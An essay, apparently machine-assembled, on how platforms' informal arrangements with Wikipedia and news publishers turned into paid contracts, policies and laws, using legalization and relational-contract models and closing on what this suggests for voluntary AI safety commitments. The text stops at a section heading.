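# From goodwill to contract: how platforms came to owe payment to Wikipedia and news publishers, and what that suggests for voluntary AI safety commitments

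## What separates goodwill from a binding deal?

Platforms, the companies that run search engines, social networks and AI assistants, show people a great deal of material made by others. Some of it comes from knowledge institutions, which are organisations that produce or maintain reliable information, such as newspaper publishers and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. For years, almost nobody wrote down the terms between the two. Platforms copied headlines, snippets (the line or two of text under a search result) and extracts from encyclopedia articles. In return they sent readers to the source and occasionally gave money, as donations to Wikimedia or grants to newsrooms. A publisher that disliked this arrangement had little basis for a complaint, because a platform could copy more or send fewer readers without breaking any agreement.

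An informal arrangement is a pattern of give and take, or a public promise, that no court or regulator can enforce. In a binding deal, the other party, a court or a regulator can enforce the terms, and breaking them has consequences. Some of the platforms' old informal arrangements have become service contracts, licences, commitments that a regulator polices, or taxes. Others ended when a platform dropped the material. AI developers have made public safety promises that no law required. Whether those promises could change in the same way depends on what makes a deal binding, and on what keeps an informal arrangement going without legal enforcement.

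### Obligation, precision, delegation

Hardness comes in degrees. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed three scales for how far a rule between states has become law. Obligation is the extent to which the rule legally binds the parties, so that a breach opens them to legal claims. Precision is how clearly the rule fixes what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they have handed to third parties, such as courts or arbitrators, to interpret the rule and settle disputes. Each scale can vary without the others. The scheme grew out of the study of treaties, but it carries over to dealings between companies without much strain:

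| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A donation to an encyclopedia | None once the money has arrived | Exact for this year's sum, nothing on next year's | None |
| A public pledge to support journalism | Low | Varies, often low | None |
| A contract for paid access to data | High | High | High: a court or arbitrator, if either party asks |
| A statute that caps a pollutant | High | High | High: courts and a government agency |

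The statute is Abbott and colleagues' example of hard law. The pledge is harder to classify, because a company can write one in great detail without being legally bound by it. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories stated explicitly that it did not legally bind them. A vaguely worded rule also need not be soft. The Sherman Act, the American competition statute, prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade" and leaves courts to decide case by case what that covers. Abbott and colleagues rank this combination of vague wording and a third party with strong authority to interpret it almost level with full law, and above precise treaties that have no such third party. When no third party is responsible for interpreting a vague rule, the people it governs usually interpret it themselves.

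Drafters can also weaken the obligations in a binding document. The articles of the International Monetary Fund require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies. Most arms control agreements let a state withdraw if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A commercial contract with a similar exit clause would be legally binding but would constrain the parties little more than a pledge.

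A commitment's hardness is separate from how strict it is and from whether parties comply with it. A non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty, and an enforceable contract can require very little. Rules sometimes harden over time, but not always. States began protecting the ozone layer in 1985 with a binding but vague convention, added precise rules in the Montreal Protocol two years later, and then developed a procedure for dealing with non-compliance that still stops short of a court. In contrast, the whaling regime stayed at about the same level of legalisation throughout, and exchange-rate rules became softer.

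### Why goodwill can last

An arrangement can work despite a low score on all three scales. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) reports interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies, nearly all with plants in Wisconsin, and six law firms. Many of the firms gave little thought to legal remedies when planning their dealings. One maker of printed packaging checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that between 59.5 and 75 per cent, depending on the year, had no agreed terms or no contract at all, although it could not salvage packaging that a customer refused. All ten purchasing agents asked about cancellation expected to cancel orders freely and pay only the seller's major expenses, although the law would have added the lost profit. Seven interviewees worked for firms that used a type of supply agreement that Wisconsin courts probably would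 not enforce. None of them thought this mattered, including three company lawyers who knew the law.

These firms kept their promises to protect future orders. A supplier who let a customer down lost that customer's repeat business and, because purchasing agents gossiped, other customers' business too. "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business," one agent said. Some businessmen also thought detailed contracts did harm, because the other side would then do only what the contract required. Firms did use contracts when the work was complex and long-running, when a default could do great damage, or when a lender or the government insisted. They sued when no relationship remained to protect. Perhaps the most common business contract case to reach the appeal courts involved a dealer whose franchise the manufacturer had already ended.

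Macaulay warned that his sample might mislead. Much of the discipline he described also came from salesmen and buyers who had known each other for up to 25 years, and a search engine and a local newspaper have no such personal ties. The incentive to keep a promise in order to win the next order applies more readily to other settings. Economists have since formalized this incentive. They call an understanding that both sides keep because they value future dealings a relational contract. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, state that what a party would gain at once by breaking its word has to be smaller than what the continuing relationship is worth to it.

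Let g be the one-time gain from breaking the arrangement, v the yearly value of keeping it, and d, a number between 0 and 1, the weight that a party puts on next year compared with this one. Next year's v is worth d × v today, the following year's d² × v, and so on without end. The series adds up to d/(1 − d) × v, so the arrangement holds if

g ≤ d/(1 − d) × v.

A newspaper might tolerate a search engine's copying because it gets readers in return. In this example, it could gain 10 by suing, but the search engine would then drop it for good. If d is 0.8, then d/(1 − d) is 4. When the readers are worth 4 a year (v = 4), the future is worth 16, so the newspaper doesn't sue. If the search engine then starts answering questions on its own page, fewer people click through and v falls to 2. The future is now worth 8, less than the gain from suing, so the newspaper sues. It would do so whenever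 v was below 2.5. For the search engine, v would consist mostly of reputation, along with a supply of material it can use without a dispute.

*Relational Incentive Contracts*, a survey by Malcomson (2010), gives two refinements. First, v counts only what a party gets beyond its best alternative. Second, if a breach might go unnoticed, g has to be divided by the probability of detection. Suppose an AI developer could gain 10 by quietly skipping a safety test it had promised to run. With v at 4, the future is worth 16. If the chance of exposure is even, the effective temptation is 10/0.5 = 20, which exceeds 16, so the promise fails. If outsiders were certain to find out, the temptation would be only 10 and the promise would hold.

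Malcomson also shows that when the parties can pay each other, cooperation depends on their joint gain from continuing, because the side that gains more can pay the other to stay. A grant of 1 a year would raise the newspaper's v from 2 to 3 and the value of its future to 12. That would keep it from suing, even without a contract, provided that the search engine gains enough from the continued relationship to keep paying. Some of the old donations and grants may have worked this way, whatever the givers intended.

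People do not behave quite as the formula predicts. Malcomson describes an experiment by Brown and colleagues in which repeated dealings raised performance far above the level of one-off dealings, as expected. But performance stayed above the minimum even in the final round, when participants had nothing left to lose, because they were repaying earlier generosity. This is weak evidence that large companies would do the same, and Malcomson points out that an experiment of a few hours cannot show how long such reciprocity lasts.

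### What each side gets if talks fail

A party's outside option is what it gets if it reaches no deal. Baker and colleagues use a standard bargaining rule in which the buyer pays the seller's outside option, which is what the goods would fetch elsewhere, plus half of the extra value the goods have for this buyer. If an archive of articles is worth 12 to a platform and 4 to the next-best buyer, the price is 8. If a rival appears who values the same archive at 8, the price rises to 10.

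All this assumes that the seller can withhold the goods. In the same model, a buyer who already owns whatever the producer makes can take it without paying, and the producer, expecting this, makes no effort. An institution whose text anyone may lawfully copy is in nearly the same position as that producer. The prediction of no effort clearly doesn't fit volunteers who write an encyclopedia for its own sake, but the prediction of no payment largely does.

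Each side has reasons to bluff about its alternatives to a deal. According to *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), a party that alone knows its outside option wants to understate it when it has the bargaining power, so that its promises are more convincing and it can then renege. When the other side has the bargaining power, that party wants to overstate the option to capture more of the gain. A platform's claim that it barely needs news, or that it values journalism above all, is therefore poor evidence of what it would do without a deal.

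Having a mediocre formal contract to fall back on can make a better informal arrangement impossible, a result that surprised Gibbons, Baker and Murphy (2022), who look back on it in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*. The newspaper's v of 4 assumed that the alternative to goodwill was worth nothing. If a fallback licence is worth 2 a year, goodwill is worth only 2 more than the licence. The value of future cooperation then falls to 8 while the temptation is still 10, so an arrangement worth 4 a year gives way to one worth 2. But where the formal contract is too poor to attract anyone by itself, improving it strengthens the informal promises around it. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, likewise treat hard and soft law in international governance as alternatives, complements and antagonists.

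Law changes people's outside options even if they never see a judge. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) studied divorce in the United States, where estimates suggested that fewer than one case in ten was contested in court. It argued that court rules also shape private settlements, because each spouse can bargain on the basis of what a judge would impose if they failed to agree. The shadow of the law is the effect that an expected ruling or statute has on private agreements. Macaulay had noticed this effect among manufacturers who never mentioned their rights. It still mattered whether a firm was demanding what both sides conceded was a right or begging for a favour.

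Suppose that the newspaper would win 30 if its case succeeded, that both sides put its chances at 40 per cent, and that a trial would cost each of them 2. The newspaper expects to gain 12 − 2 = 10 from suing, and the search engine expects to lose 12 + 2 = 14. Leaving the lost readers aside, any payment between 10 and 14 suits both better than a trial. If a court then decides a similar case in a publisher's favour and the chances rise to 70 per cent, the range moves up to between 19 and 23. The old goodwill arrangement fails as well, because the newspaper now expects 19 from suing and the readers were worth only 16 even at full traffic. If the two sides read the law differently, the range can disappear. A newspaper that puts its chances at 70 per cent will refuse anything under 19, while a search engine that puts them at 20 per cent will pay at most 8, so they go to court.

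Mnookin and Kornhauser wrote that no theory of bargaining could confidently predict how a change in the rules would change the outcomes. They also explained why people who cannot count on courts prefer instalments. A father who pays child support monthly can stop paying if the mother blocks his visits, even though most states forbade linking support to visits. A platform that renews a newsroom's grants one year at a time has similar leverage over it.

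### Pressures that could harden an arrangement

Seven pressures could push platforms and knowledge institutions out of an informal arrangement:

- Rising cost to the source. If a platform's automated requests cost an institution more to serve each year, its v shrinks even while the readers keep coming.
- Loss of traffic in return. Fewer visitors cut v directly, as in the newspaper's case.
- Legal risk. A stronger claim raises what the source could win in court and what the platform would pay to avoid going there.
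- Power to withhold. An institution that can lock its material away, by technical or legal means, has something to sell.
- The buyer's need for a guarantee. A company that builds a product on someone else's data may want a service level agreement, a contract that guarantees speed, reliability and support. Goodwill cannot supply one.
- Rival buyers. Competition improves the source's outside option and with it the price.
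- A credible threat of legislation. A bill can change private bargains before any vote, though a platform that can cheaply do without the material may prefer to drop it.

Several of these factors tend to appear together, which makes it hard to tell which one produced a given deal. Timing and terms help somewhat. Contracts that arise from a buyer's need for reliability should appear even where no legislation is pending, and should specify service levels. Deals prompted by a bill should cluster around its passage, and should lapse or shrink if the threat it poses goes away.

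## Why did search and AI companies start paying for Wikipedia, which is free?

Volunteers write Wikipedia under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text, provided they credit the source and release any adaptation on the same terms. Portulans Institute's *What Wikipedia Can Teach Us About Innovation* explains that this permission covers commercial reuse. A search engine can therefore download the whole encyclopedia and show extracts to its users without owing the Wikimedia Foundation anything. In the bargaining model of Baker and colleagues, a buyer who can simply take the goods doesn't pay for them. Google nonetheless became a paying customer in 2022, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had done the same by January 2026. The text was still free, but the companies were paying for a dependable way of getting it.

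### Readers and gifts in return for text

*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025), by Foundation employees Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, describes Wikipedia's informal arrangement with search engines, in which encyclopedia content was a critical part of search results and the results brought readers back to the site. Wikipedia carries no advertising, and it finds its editors and donors among those readers. In the year to June 2020, donations made up $120.4 million of the $129.2 million the Foundation took in, according to *Wikipedia's Deep Ties to Big Tech*, a critical article that the Institute for New Economic Thinking published in 2021.

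The exchange became less balanced once platforms began showing Wikipedia's text on their own pages. Google put extracts in boxes beside its results. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa used Wikipedia by default to answer common questions, and for a few years Facebook showed summaries in its news feed to help users check facts. People who hear an answer from a smart speaker don't see Wikipedia's donation banners. The technology writer Anil Dash recalls that the companies often didn't tell the Foundation before they started (Dash (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*), which left the non-profit to handle requests from millions of extra users.

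At the World Economic Forum in 2019, Google announced a gift of $7.5 million to the Wikimedia Foundation and its endowment, equal to about 6 per cent of the Foundation's revenue in the year to June 2020. The gift did not entitle Google to any service, so if the Foundation had suddenly changed its data format and broken a feature in Google's search engine, it would not have owed Google a repair.

### Why the companies preferred a fee

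By 2021, according to the Foundation's own staff, volunteers had long felt that the companies "should do more to reinvest" in the projects. Foundation representatives told INET that the large technology firms were uncomfortable with supporting Wikipedia through donations and would rather pay an explicit fee for a service. The firms wanted a contract with a service level agreement, and the Foundation argued that its existing legal structure did not let it offer either. It therefore set up a subsidiary in Delaware and in October 2021 launched Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid data service for large commercial users.

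This account of what the buyers wanted comes from the seller, which stood to gain from it, but it is plausible. A firm whose voice assistant depends on a daily feed needs someone to call when the feed stops. Its managers can also budget for a supplier more easily than they can justify a yearly gift to a charity, particularly one that asks the public for small donations.

Enterprise delivers data through application programming interfaces (APIs), channels through which one program requests data from another. TechInformed's *Wikimedia Enterprise brings Amazon, Meta and Microsoft into paid Wikipedia data access* describes three of them. One returns the latest version of an article on demand, one supplies bulk files that Enterprise refreshes every hour, and one streams edits as they happen. Suppose that a head of state dies and an editor changes the article within minutes. A customer with the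 live stream has the change almost at once, while a company that relies on a bulk file from two weeks ago will go on describing a living person. For those who need less, there are free alternatives:

| Route | Price | What the user gets | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bulk files ("dumps") | Free | The text of the encyclopedia in large files | None |
| Public APIs | Free | Single requests, with hourly limits since 2026 | None |
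| Enterprise free tier | Free | 5,000 on-demand requests a month and bulk files twice a month | None |
| Enterprise paid tier | By contract | High-volume requests, hourly bulk files, a live stream of edits | Service level agreement |

The figures for the free tier come from Wikimedia Enterprise's *Enhanced Free API Accounts*, which announced an improvement on the earlier limits of 10,000 requests in total and one bulk file a month. Enterprise can be generous with the free tier because its paying customers want volume, freshness and a guarantee, and a small free allowance provides none of these.

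Paying customers also get the data in a cleaner form. Programs that read Wikipedia's web pages have long had trouble with tables and references, so Enterprise supplies both already sorted into labelled fields. It adds scores that estimate how badly an article needs sources and how unreliable its present ones are. A competent engineering team could do much of this itself from the free files, but companies pay partly to have someone else do the tedious work and keep it working when the site changes.

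### Customers and accounts

Google was the first company the Foundation named as a paying customer, in 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Growth was slow for a while. By the end of June 2025, the paid tier had 13 commercial customers, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's latest accounts. That total includes organisations on trial and some that paid in kind, so fewer than 13 may have been paying cash. New customers included the search engine Ecosia and the AI companies Pleias, ProRata.ai and Nomic AI.

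In January 2026, on Wikipedia's 25th birthday, the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as paying customers. It did not disclose the financial terms, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. Foundation policy allows customers to stay anonymous, so these companies may have started paying some time before the announcement.

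The accounts changed sharply within a year:

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.4 million | $8.3 million |
| Expenses | $3.8 million | $4.4 million |
| Net result | loss of $0.4 million | profit of $3.9 million |

Since January 2022 Wikimedia Enterprise had made a cumulative profit of $646,000, so one good year had repaid its earlier losses of about $3.2 million. It supplied 4 per cent of the Foundation's revenue. Profit also helped it sell to customers, who could rely on its guarantee of service only if it stayed in business. Enterprise told them the profit was a sign that "we are here to stay".

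Internet hosting cost Enterprise $478,000, less than 6 per cent of what customers paid. That makes it hard to describe the fees as mere cost recovery, at least if the cost means only that of serving the customers' own requests. The Foundation can reply that the figure leaves out the cost of the rest of the site, on which the product depends. Volunteers also supply the articles for free.

Enterprise set a modest goal for 2025–26 of raising revenue by at least 10 per cent, with an emphasis on AI. The accounts for that year, the first to cover contracts signed after June 2025, did not appear to be out by early December 2026. In its 2026–27 plan, the Wikimedia Foundation again lists Enterprise among the income sources it wants to grow.

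No bill or court ruling prompted the first contracts. They specified service levels, which is consistent with buyers wanting reliability. But revenue jumped in a year when AI companies were also putting a much heavier load on Wikimedia's servers.

### Bots, missing readers and the 2026 limits

Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers. People mostly look at the same articles, so these copies can answer most of their requests cheaply. A crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, also reads articles that nobody has opened for months. Those requests go to a core data centre, which costs far more. Mueller and colleagues found that bots made up about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of this expensive traffic. A bot's page view was therefore about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive. The staff had noticed that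 only a fraction of the costly requests came from clients that ran JavaScript, as an ordinary web browser does. A scraper that imitates a browser well would not be detected this way, which is one reason to treat 65 per cent as a minimum.

When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his page on English Wikipedia drew more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers handled. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and some of Wikimedia's internet connections were full for about an hour. Demand for images and video had already grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because scrapers were collecting openly licensed pictures for AI models, which left less spare capacity for a surge in human visitors.

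A Wikipedia editor who writes as HaeB thought the Foundation was partly to blame. It had long told bulk users to download dumps of the text and leave the live site alone, but it had offered no public dump of its media files for more than a decade. Enterprise did not appear to sell them either, so anyone who wanted the 144 million files had no considerate way to get them. Mueller replied that bots also scraped material that was available in dumps or through Enterprise, because companies preferred one tool that worked on every website to a special arrangement with Wikimedia. Both points seem right, but Mueller's is more relevant to the contracts, since it means that offering a good alternative to scraping is not enough to get scrapers to use it.

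Meanwhile, platforms were sending fewer readers back to Wikipedia. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, cited estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb that visits fell by 23 per cent, or 1.1 billion a month, between 2022 and 2025. The article casts doubt on AI summaries as the cause and attributes the fall to younger people's habit of scrolling through fragments. A University of Washington paper partly supports that doubt. It found that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's results, cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 per cent (Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*). Google disputes the measure. The two figures cover different periods and count different things, but a 5 per cent loss of referrals cannot account for most of a 23 per cent loss of visits.

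The old bargain was failing because Wikipedia's costs were rising while it got fewer readers in return. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, complained that people did not donate "to subsidize OpenAI costing us a ton of money" (quoted in The Signpost, 2025). Asked about legal action, he said that he didn't know, and that shaming the companies would probably work because they were full of engineers who loved Wikipedia. The threat was reputational because Wikimedia's legal position was weak, at least on copying itself.

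The Foundation could, however, limit use of its servers. In *New global API rate limits* (2 March 2026), Jonathan Tweed, a product manager at the Foundation, announced limits on requests to the public APIs. About a third of those requests came from clients that did not identify themselves, and the Foundation wanted to reduce that share. A client known only by its internet address may make 500 requests an hour, and one that logs in may make 10,000 (MediaWiki, *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits*). Programs that volunteers have approved may make many more. Some of the limits were still provisional in March. The MediaWiki page directs commercial users with large needs to Enterprise.

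At one request per article, a client on the lowest limit would need almost 15 years to fetch Wikipedia's 65 million articles once, and a logged-in client would need about nine months. The dumps remain free and are much faster, so nobody has lost access to the text. But under the limits, the public APIs can no longer serve as a free substitute for a live commercial feed.

Limits on the free route can raise the price a buyer will accept. Suppose the paid feed is worth 12 to a company and the free route is worth 9. The feed adds 3, so if the two sides split the gain equally, the company pays 1.5. If the limits reduce the value of the free route to 5, the feed adds 7 and the fee rises to 3.5. For a company that can evade the limits, the free route is still worth 9, so the fee stays at 1.5.

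Scrapers often evade blocks. As of July 2026, the Foundation could stop only about 30 per cent of abusive requests, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026), which ChinaTechNews reposted. (The same article attributes nearly a third of the most intensive demand to automated scraping, far below the Foundation's figure of 65 per cent. It may have used the share of unidentified API requests instead.) MediaWiki's notes on responsible reuse explain that scrapers forge their identities and send requests through home internet connections to pass for people, so strict blocking would block genuine readers too. Some crawlers also ignore robots.txt, the file in which a site asks them to stay away from certain pages.

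Large companies do not always burden Wikimedia deliberately. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a presentation by the Foundation managers Petrillo and Müller, observes that several teams in one firm may take the same data without knowing about each other. A contract with the firm's search division may not stop a crawler run by its AI researchers. Wikimedia Enterprise says its long-term contracts have reduced the burden of scraping, but gives no figure.

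The limits probably most affect firms that identify themselves and have reputations to protect, which are also the most likely customers. But the limits came too late to explain Google's 2022 contract or the 2024–25 revenue. If they have pushed any firm into paying, the evidence will be in renewals and in contracts signed after March 2026.

### A ceiling on commercial income

When Enterprise started, volunteers worried about what a charity might do for its largest customers. In October 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation's Board of Trustees responded with a statement of principles about the new revenue, which the Foundation turned into a formal policy on 28 May 2025. The policy caps commercial sales and contracts at 30 per cent of total revenue in a financial year. The Board must receive advance notice of unusually large or risky agreements, normally with seven business days to comment, and the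 Foundation must publish Enterprise's revenue and expenses at least once a year. Under a separate human rights policy, staff review every customer who wants the paid tier.

Commercial income is far below the 30 per cent ceiling. Enterprise's $8.3 million in 2024–25 was 4 per cent of the total, which implies about $199 million from other sources. If that amount stayed constant, commercial income could grow to about $85 million, roughly ten times the 2024–25 figure, before it reached the ceiling. That would take about 24 years at 10 per cent annual growth, or less than three years at the 148 per cent growth of 2024–25, although that pace is unlikely to last.

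The policy partly hardened the Foundation's promise to its volunteers and donors. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the promise became much more precise, since anyone can check a percentage against published accounts. It gained little in delegation, because the Board wrote the rule and can change it, and the policy gives no donor or editor a right to sue over a breach. The policy provides for a review every three years.

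Volunteers have one means of enforcement that needs no court. The free licence lets them "fork" Wikipedia, meaning copy everything and carry on elsewhere without the Foundation. Spanish-speaking editors did so in 2002, partly out of concern about advertising, and HaeB argues that the possibility of another fork is very likely a major reason why Wikipedia carries no advertisements today. The threat works only while copying the projects is practical. The Foundation's robot policy of April 2025 asked automated users to download media files at less than 25 megabits a second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. At that speed, a full copy of the 144 million files would take nearly six years if they averaged 4 megabytes each. Foundation staff said in 2025 that they were considering new dumps or rate-limited access and did not intend to block all downloading of images.

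### Is it enclosure?

Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, find the paid-access deals "uncomfortably close" to enclosure, the process by which landowners fenced off common land for private gain. They object to the terms more than to the payment itself. They would charge AI firms a levy for heavy use, and they call pricing such access a minimal condition for reciprocity. In their view, a deal becomes enclosure when its terms are opaque, a few firms supply most of the money and the community has no meaningful say. Wikipedia's priorities would then drift towards those of any funder that could threaten to leave.

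They are wrong that the Foundation began to pursue licensing deals only after scraping had become unsustainable and Wales had publicly urged AI companies, in November 2025, to pay. By then Enterprise was four years old, Google had been a customer for three years, and the service had recovered its start-up losses. The November appeal directed companies to this existing product, as the headline and summary of *Wikipedia tells AI companies to stop scraping and start paying* (Çıtak, 2025) show. The contracts did not license the text, which was already free. The correction matters to the argument because the Foundation would have been in a weaker position if it had turned to its heaviest users in desperation. Instead, it built a product at the request of some of them and could do without the money.

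The Foundation's accounts suggest that it depends little on Enterprise customers. If all of them had left in 2025, it would have lost 4 per cent of its revenue. It also had savings of $180.3 million in net assets, which INET calculated in 2021 could run its servers for 75 years, counting only the hosting bill of $2.4 million a year. The Foundation's own estimate of what the website cost to maintain was about $34 million a year, which the same assets would cover for a little over five years. Even that is enough for the Foundation to refuse a customer who asked for favours.

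The 30 per cent cap protects against this danger less well than it seems to, because it limits total commercial income but not how much comes from any one customer. If commercial income reached the cap and a single company paid half of it, that company would supply 15 per cent of the Foundation's revenue. Khattar and Kostakis ask for a limit on each client's share, which the Foundation could adopt now at almost no cost. They would also reserve some of the income for smaller language editions, whereas the policy puts it into the general fund.

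They are right that the deals are opaque. The January 2026 contracts have no public prices, customers may stay anonymous, and the annual accounts do not break down revenue by customer. An editor can learn how much Enterprise earned last year but not whether one company paid most of it. The Board sees the sensitive contracts in advance, but volunteers do not.

In an early comment on Enterprise, the education writer Stephen Downes wondered how long it would be before commercial products were the only way to reach Wikipedia (Downes). Five years after the launch, anyone can still read, download and sell its text. Free automated access has become more limited, and the volunteers who rely on it have better grounds for complaint, though most of the exemptions were designed for them. In *Wait, not like that*, White argues that AI's use of open knowledge does less harm than the prospect that AI companies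 will kill the projects that produce it. On that view, a fee does more to sustain Wikipedia than to close it off.

Payment has been less effective at getting Wikipedia credited, although the licence has always required credit. Foundation executives acknowledged in April 2024 that most of their enterprise customers did not comply with the letter or the spirit of the licence, according to *Commons Captured* (2026), a draft book. Enterprise says its contracts improve its ability to "advocate" for better attribution, a word that suggests persuasion. Credit matters to the Foundation because it leads readers, and therefore future editors and donors, back to the site. In a brief to a US court in October 2026, Wikimedia accepted AI training on copied pages but argued that chatbots must obey the licences when they fetch pages to answer questions (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's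 web retrieval is not fair use*).

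## What happened when European countries gave publishers a right to be paid?

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its text, so the Wikimedia Foundation could sell only a service. A newspaper owns the copyright in its articles, and a platform that reprinted them whole without permission would probably lose in court. But search engines and aggregators (sites that gather headlines from many outlets, such as Google News) took only a headline, a small picture and a line or two of text, and it was doubtful that copyright covered such short extracts. Publishers could block Google's crawler, but few did, because the links brought readers.

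Publishers instead asked legislators for a neighbouring right, which is similar to copyright and would let them license the online use of their articles. Germany created one in 2013, Spain imposed a compulsory fee in 2014, and the European Union required all its members to create such a right in 2019. Google responded to the early demands by offering gifts.

### Google's money for newsrooms

In late 2012 the French president, François Hollande, warned Google that he would legislate unless it reached a deal with the press. In February 2013 he and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, announced a fund for digital projects at French news organisations, and the publishers dropped their demand for a fee on links. Google offered similar grants across Europe from 2015 through its Digital News Initiative. In October 2020 it announced News Showcase, which pays publishers to put together panels of stories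 for Google's news services and sometimes to let readers past a paywall.

| Scheme | Sum | Who chose the recipients | What a recipient could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| French press fund, 2013 | €60 million | A board with members from Google, the press and outside | At most the grant for its own project |
| Digital News Initiative, 2015 | €150 million over three years | Google staff and outside experts, with a council voting on the largest grants | At most the grant for its own project |
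| News Showcase, 2020 | $1 billion over three years, worldwide | Google | The fees in its contract until the contract ended |

The grants did not set a price for snippets. A newspaper that won money for a new app was owed nothing more if Google then showed longer extracts, and had no right to a second grant. News Showcase came closer to a binding deal because it used contracts, but Google decided which publishers to invite and whether to renew.

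The timing suggests that legal pressure had some influence on Google's decisions. The French fund followed an explicit threat of legislation. Google launched the Digital News Initiative within two weeks of receiving formal antitrust charges from the European Commission in another matter. It launched News Showcase a week before a Paris court ruled on whether it had to negotiate with the French press. Google also had commercial reasons, because a search engine benefits from a healthy supply of news.

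### Germany: a right that publishers could give away

The German right took effect in August 2013. It gave publishers control over commercial use of their articles by search engines and aggregators for one year after publication. It exempted single words and "very short" extracts without defining "very short". Google responded by asking publishers to confirm that they wanted to appear in Google News for free, and most did.

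Several large publishers, including Axel Springer, assigned their rights to VG Media, a collecting society (an organisation that licenses rights for many owners). VG Media demanded a share of Google's revenue. In October 2014 Google announced that it would show only a link and headline for these publishers. VG Media gave in just before the change took effect and granted Google a free but revocable licence.

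Axel Springer held out with four of its sites, among them the newspaper *Die Welt*. After two weeks it reported that visits from Google's search results had fallen by almost 40 per cent and visits from Google News by almost 80 per cent. It then consented to free use as well. Axel Springer was campaigning for tougher regulation of Google and had an interest in publicising the damage. Its figures also covered only readers who came through Google. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2020) estimated that total visits to Axel Springer's outlets fell by about 8 per cent, which is still a lot for a publisher that relies on advertising.

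The German competition office declined to help the publishers. It decided in 2015 that Google had an objective reason for shortening their listings, because even a dominant company did not have to risk paying damages to show extracts. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that German courts could not apply the right at all, because the government had not notified the European Commission of the draft law.

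### Spain: a fee that nobody could waive

Spain tried to avoid a repeat of the German outcome with a 2014 law that barred publishers from waiving the fee for extracts. Google therefore could not ask them to allow free use. It closed the Spanish edition of Google News in December 2014, shortly before the law took effect. The service carried no advertising, and Spanish newspapers still appeared in Google's ordinary search results, so Google lost little by closing it. The newspaper association that had backed the fee then asked the government to stop the closure.

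The shutdown gave economists a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that affects one group and spares a comparable one. Publishers had long argued that people read the extracts on aggregators instead of visiting their sites. Google argued that aggregators led people to articles they would otherwise have missed. If the publishers were right, visits to Spanish news sites should have risen when Google News closed.

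Calzada and Gil's published estimate is that the closure of Google News in Spain cut daily visits to Spanish news outlets by between 8 and 14 per cent, with larger losses for outlets that had fewer visitors. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which here meant subtracting the change in visits to comparable foreign sites from the change in visits to Spanish sites over the same period. An early version of the study covered 151 news sites, 50 of them Spanish and the rest German, French and Italian, according to Copyright Evidence's *Calzada and Gil (2016)*.

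Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, used browsing records from more than 100,000 people in Spain who used Microsoft products and had agreed to share their data (Copyright Evidence, *Athey, Mobius and Pal (2017)*). They compared Google News users with a synthetic control group of similar people who did not use the service. After Google News closed in Spain, its users read about 20 per cent less news overall, and their page views at publishers' own sites fell by 10 per cent, mostly at small publishers. They replaced some of the news they had lost, but read less breaking news, less hard news and less of the news that their favourite outlets covered badly.

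The two estimates are hard to reconcile. If the closure cut page views by 10 per cent among people who used Google News, total visits should have fallen by less than 10 per cent, because many Spaniards did not use it. Calzada and Gil may have picked up the effect of something else that happened in Spain at the time, or the Microsoft sample may have contained lighter users. But neither study supports the idea that publishers gained readers. It makes sense that small sites lost more than national dailies, since a regular reader of a daily can type its address, whereas a small site depends on people coming across its stories.

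Google News returned to Spain in June 2022, after the government replaced the compulsory fee with rules that let each publisher negotiate for itself.

### France: the same offer, and an order to negotiate

The EU's copyright directive of April 2019 gave press publishers the right to authorise or prohibit online use of their publications by platforms. It exempts hyperlinks, single words and very short extracts. France wrote the right into national law three months later, in July 2019. The French version ties payment to the revenue a platform earns from the articles, directly or indirectly, and obliges platforms to hand over the data publishers need to work out what they are owed. It did not name anyone to set a price if talks failed.

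Google repeated its German tactic in France. In September 2019 it announced that it would stop showing extracts and pictures from French news publishers unless they let it use them for free. Most agreed. Publishers and the news agency AFP complained to the competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, which issued interim orders in April 2020, before making a final decision on whether Google had broken the law.

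The authority's representatives later explained the decision to an inquiry at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. They said Google had set conditions without discussion, had offered every publisher nothing, and appeared to be evading a law meant to rebalance how platforms and the press share revenue. Each of these could be an abuse by a firm as dominant in search as Google. They considered the harm to the press serious and immediate enough to justify acting early.

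The orders required Google to negotiate in good faith with any publisher who asked and to offer payment, including for the months since the law took effect. During the talks, Google could not change how it displayed that publisher's articles. The Paris court of appeal upheld the orders in October 2020.

### Why the order succeeded where the right had failed

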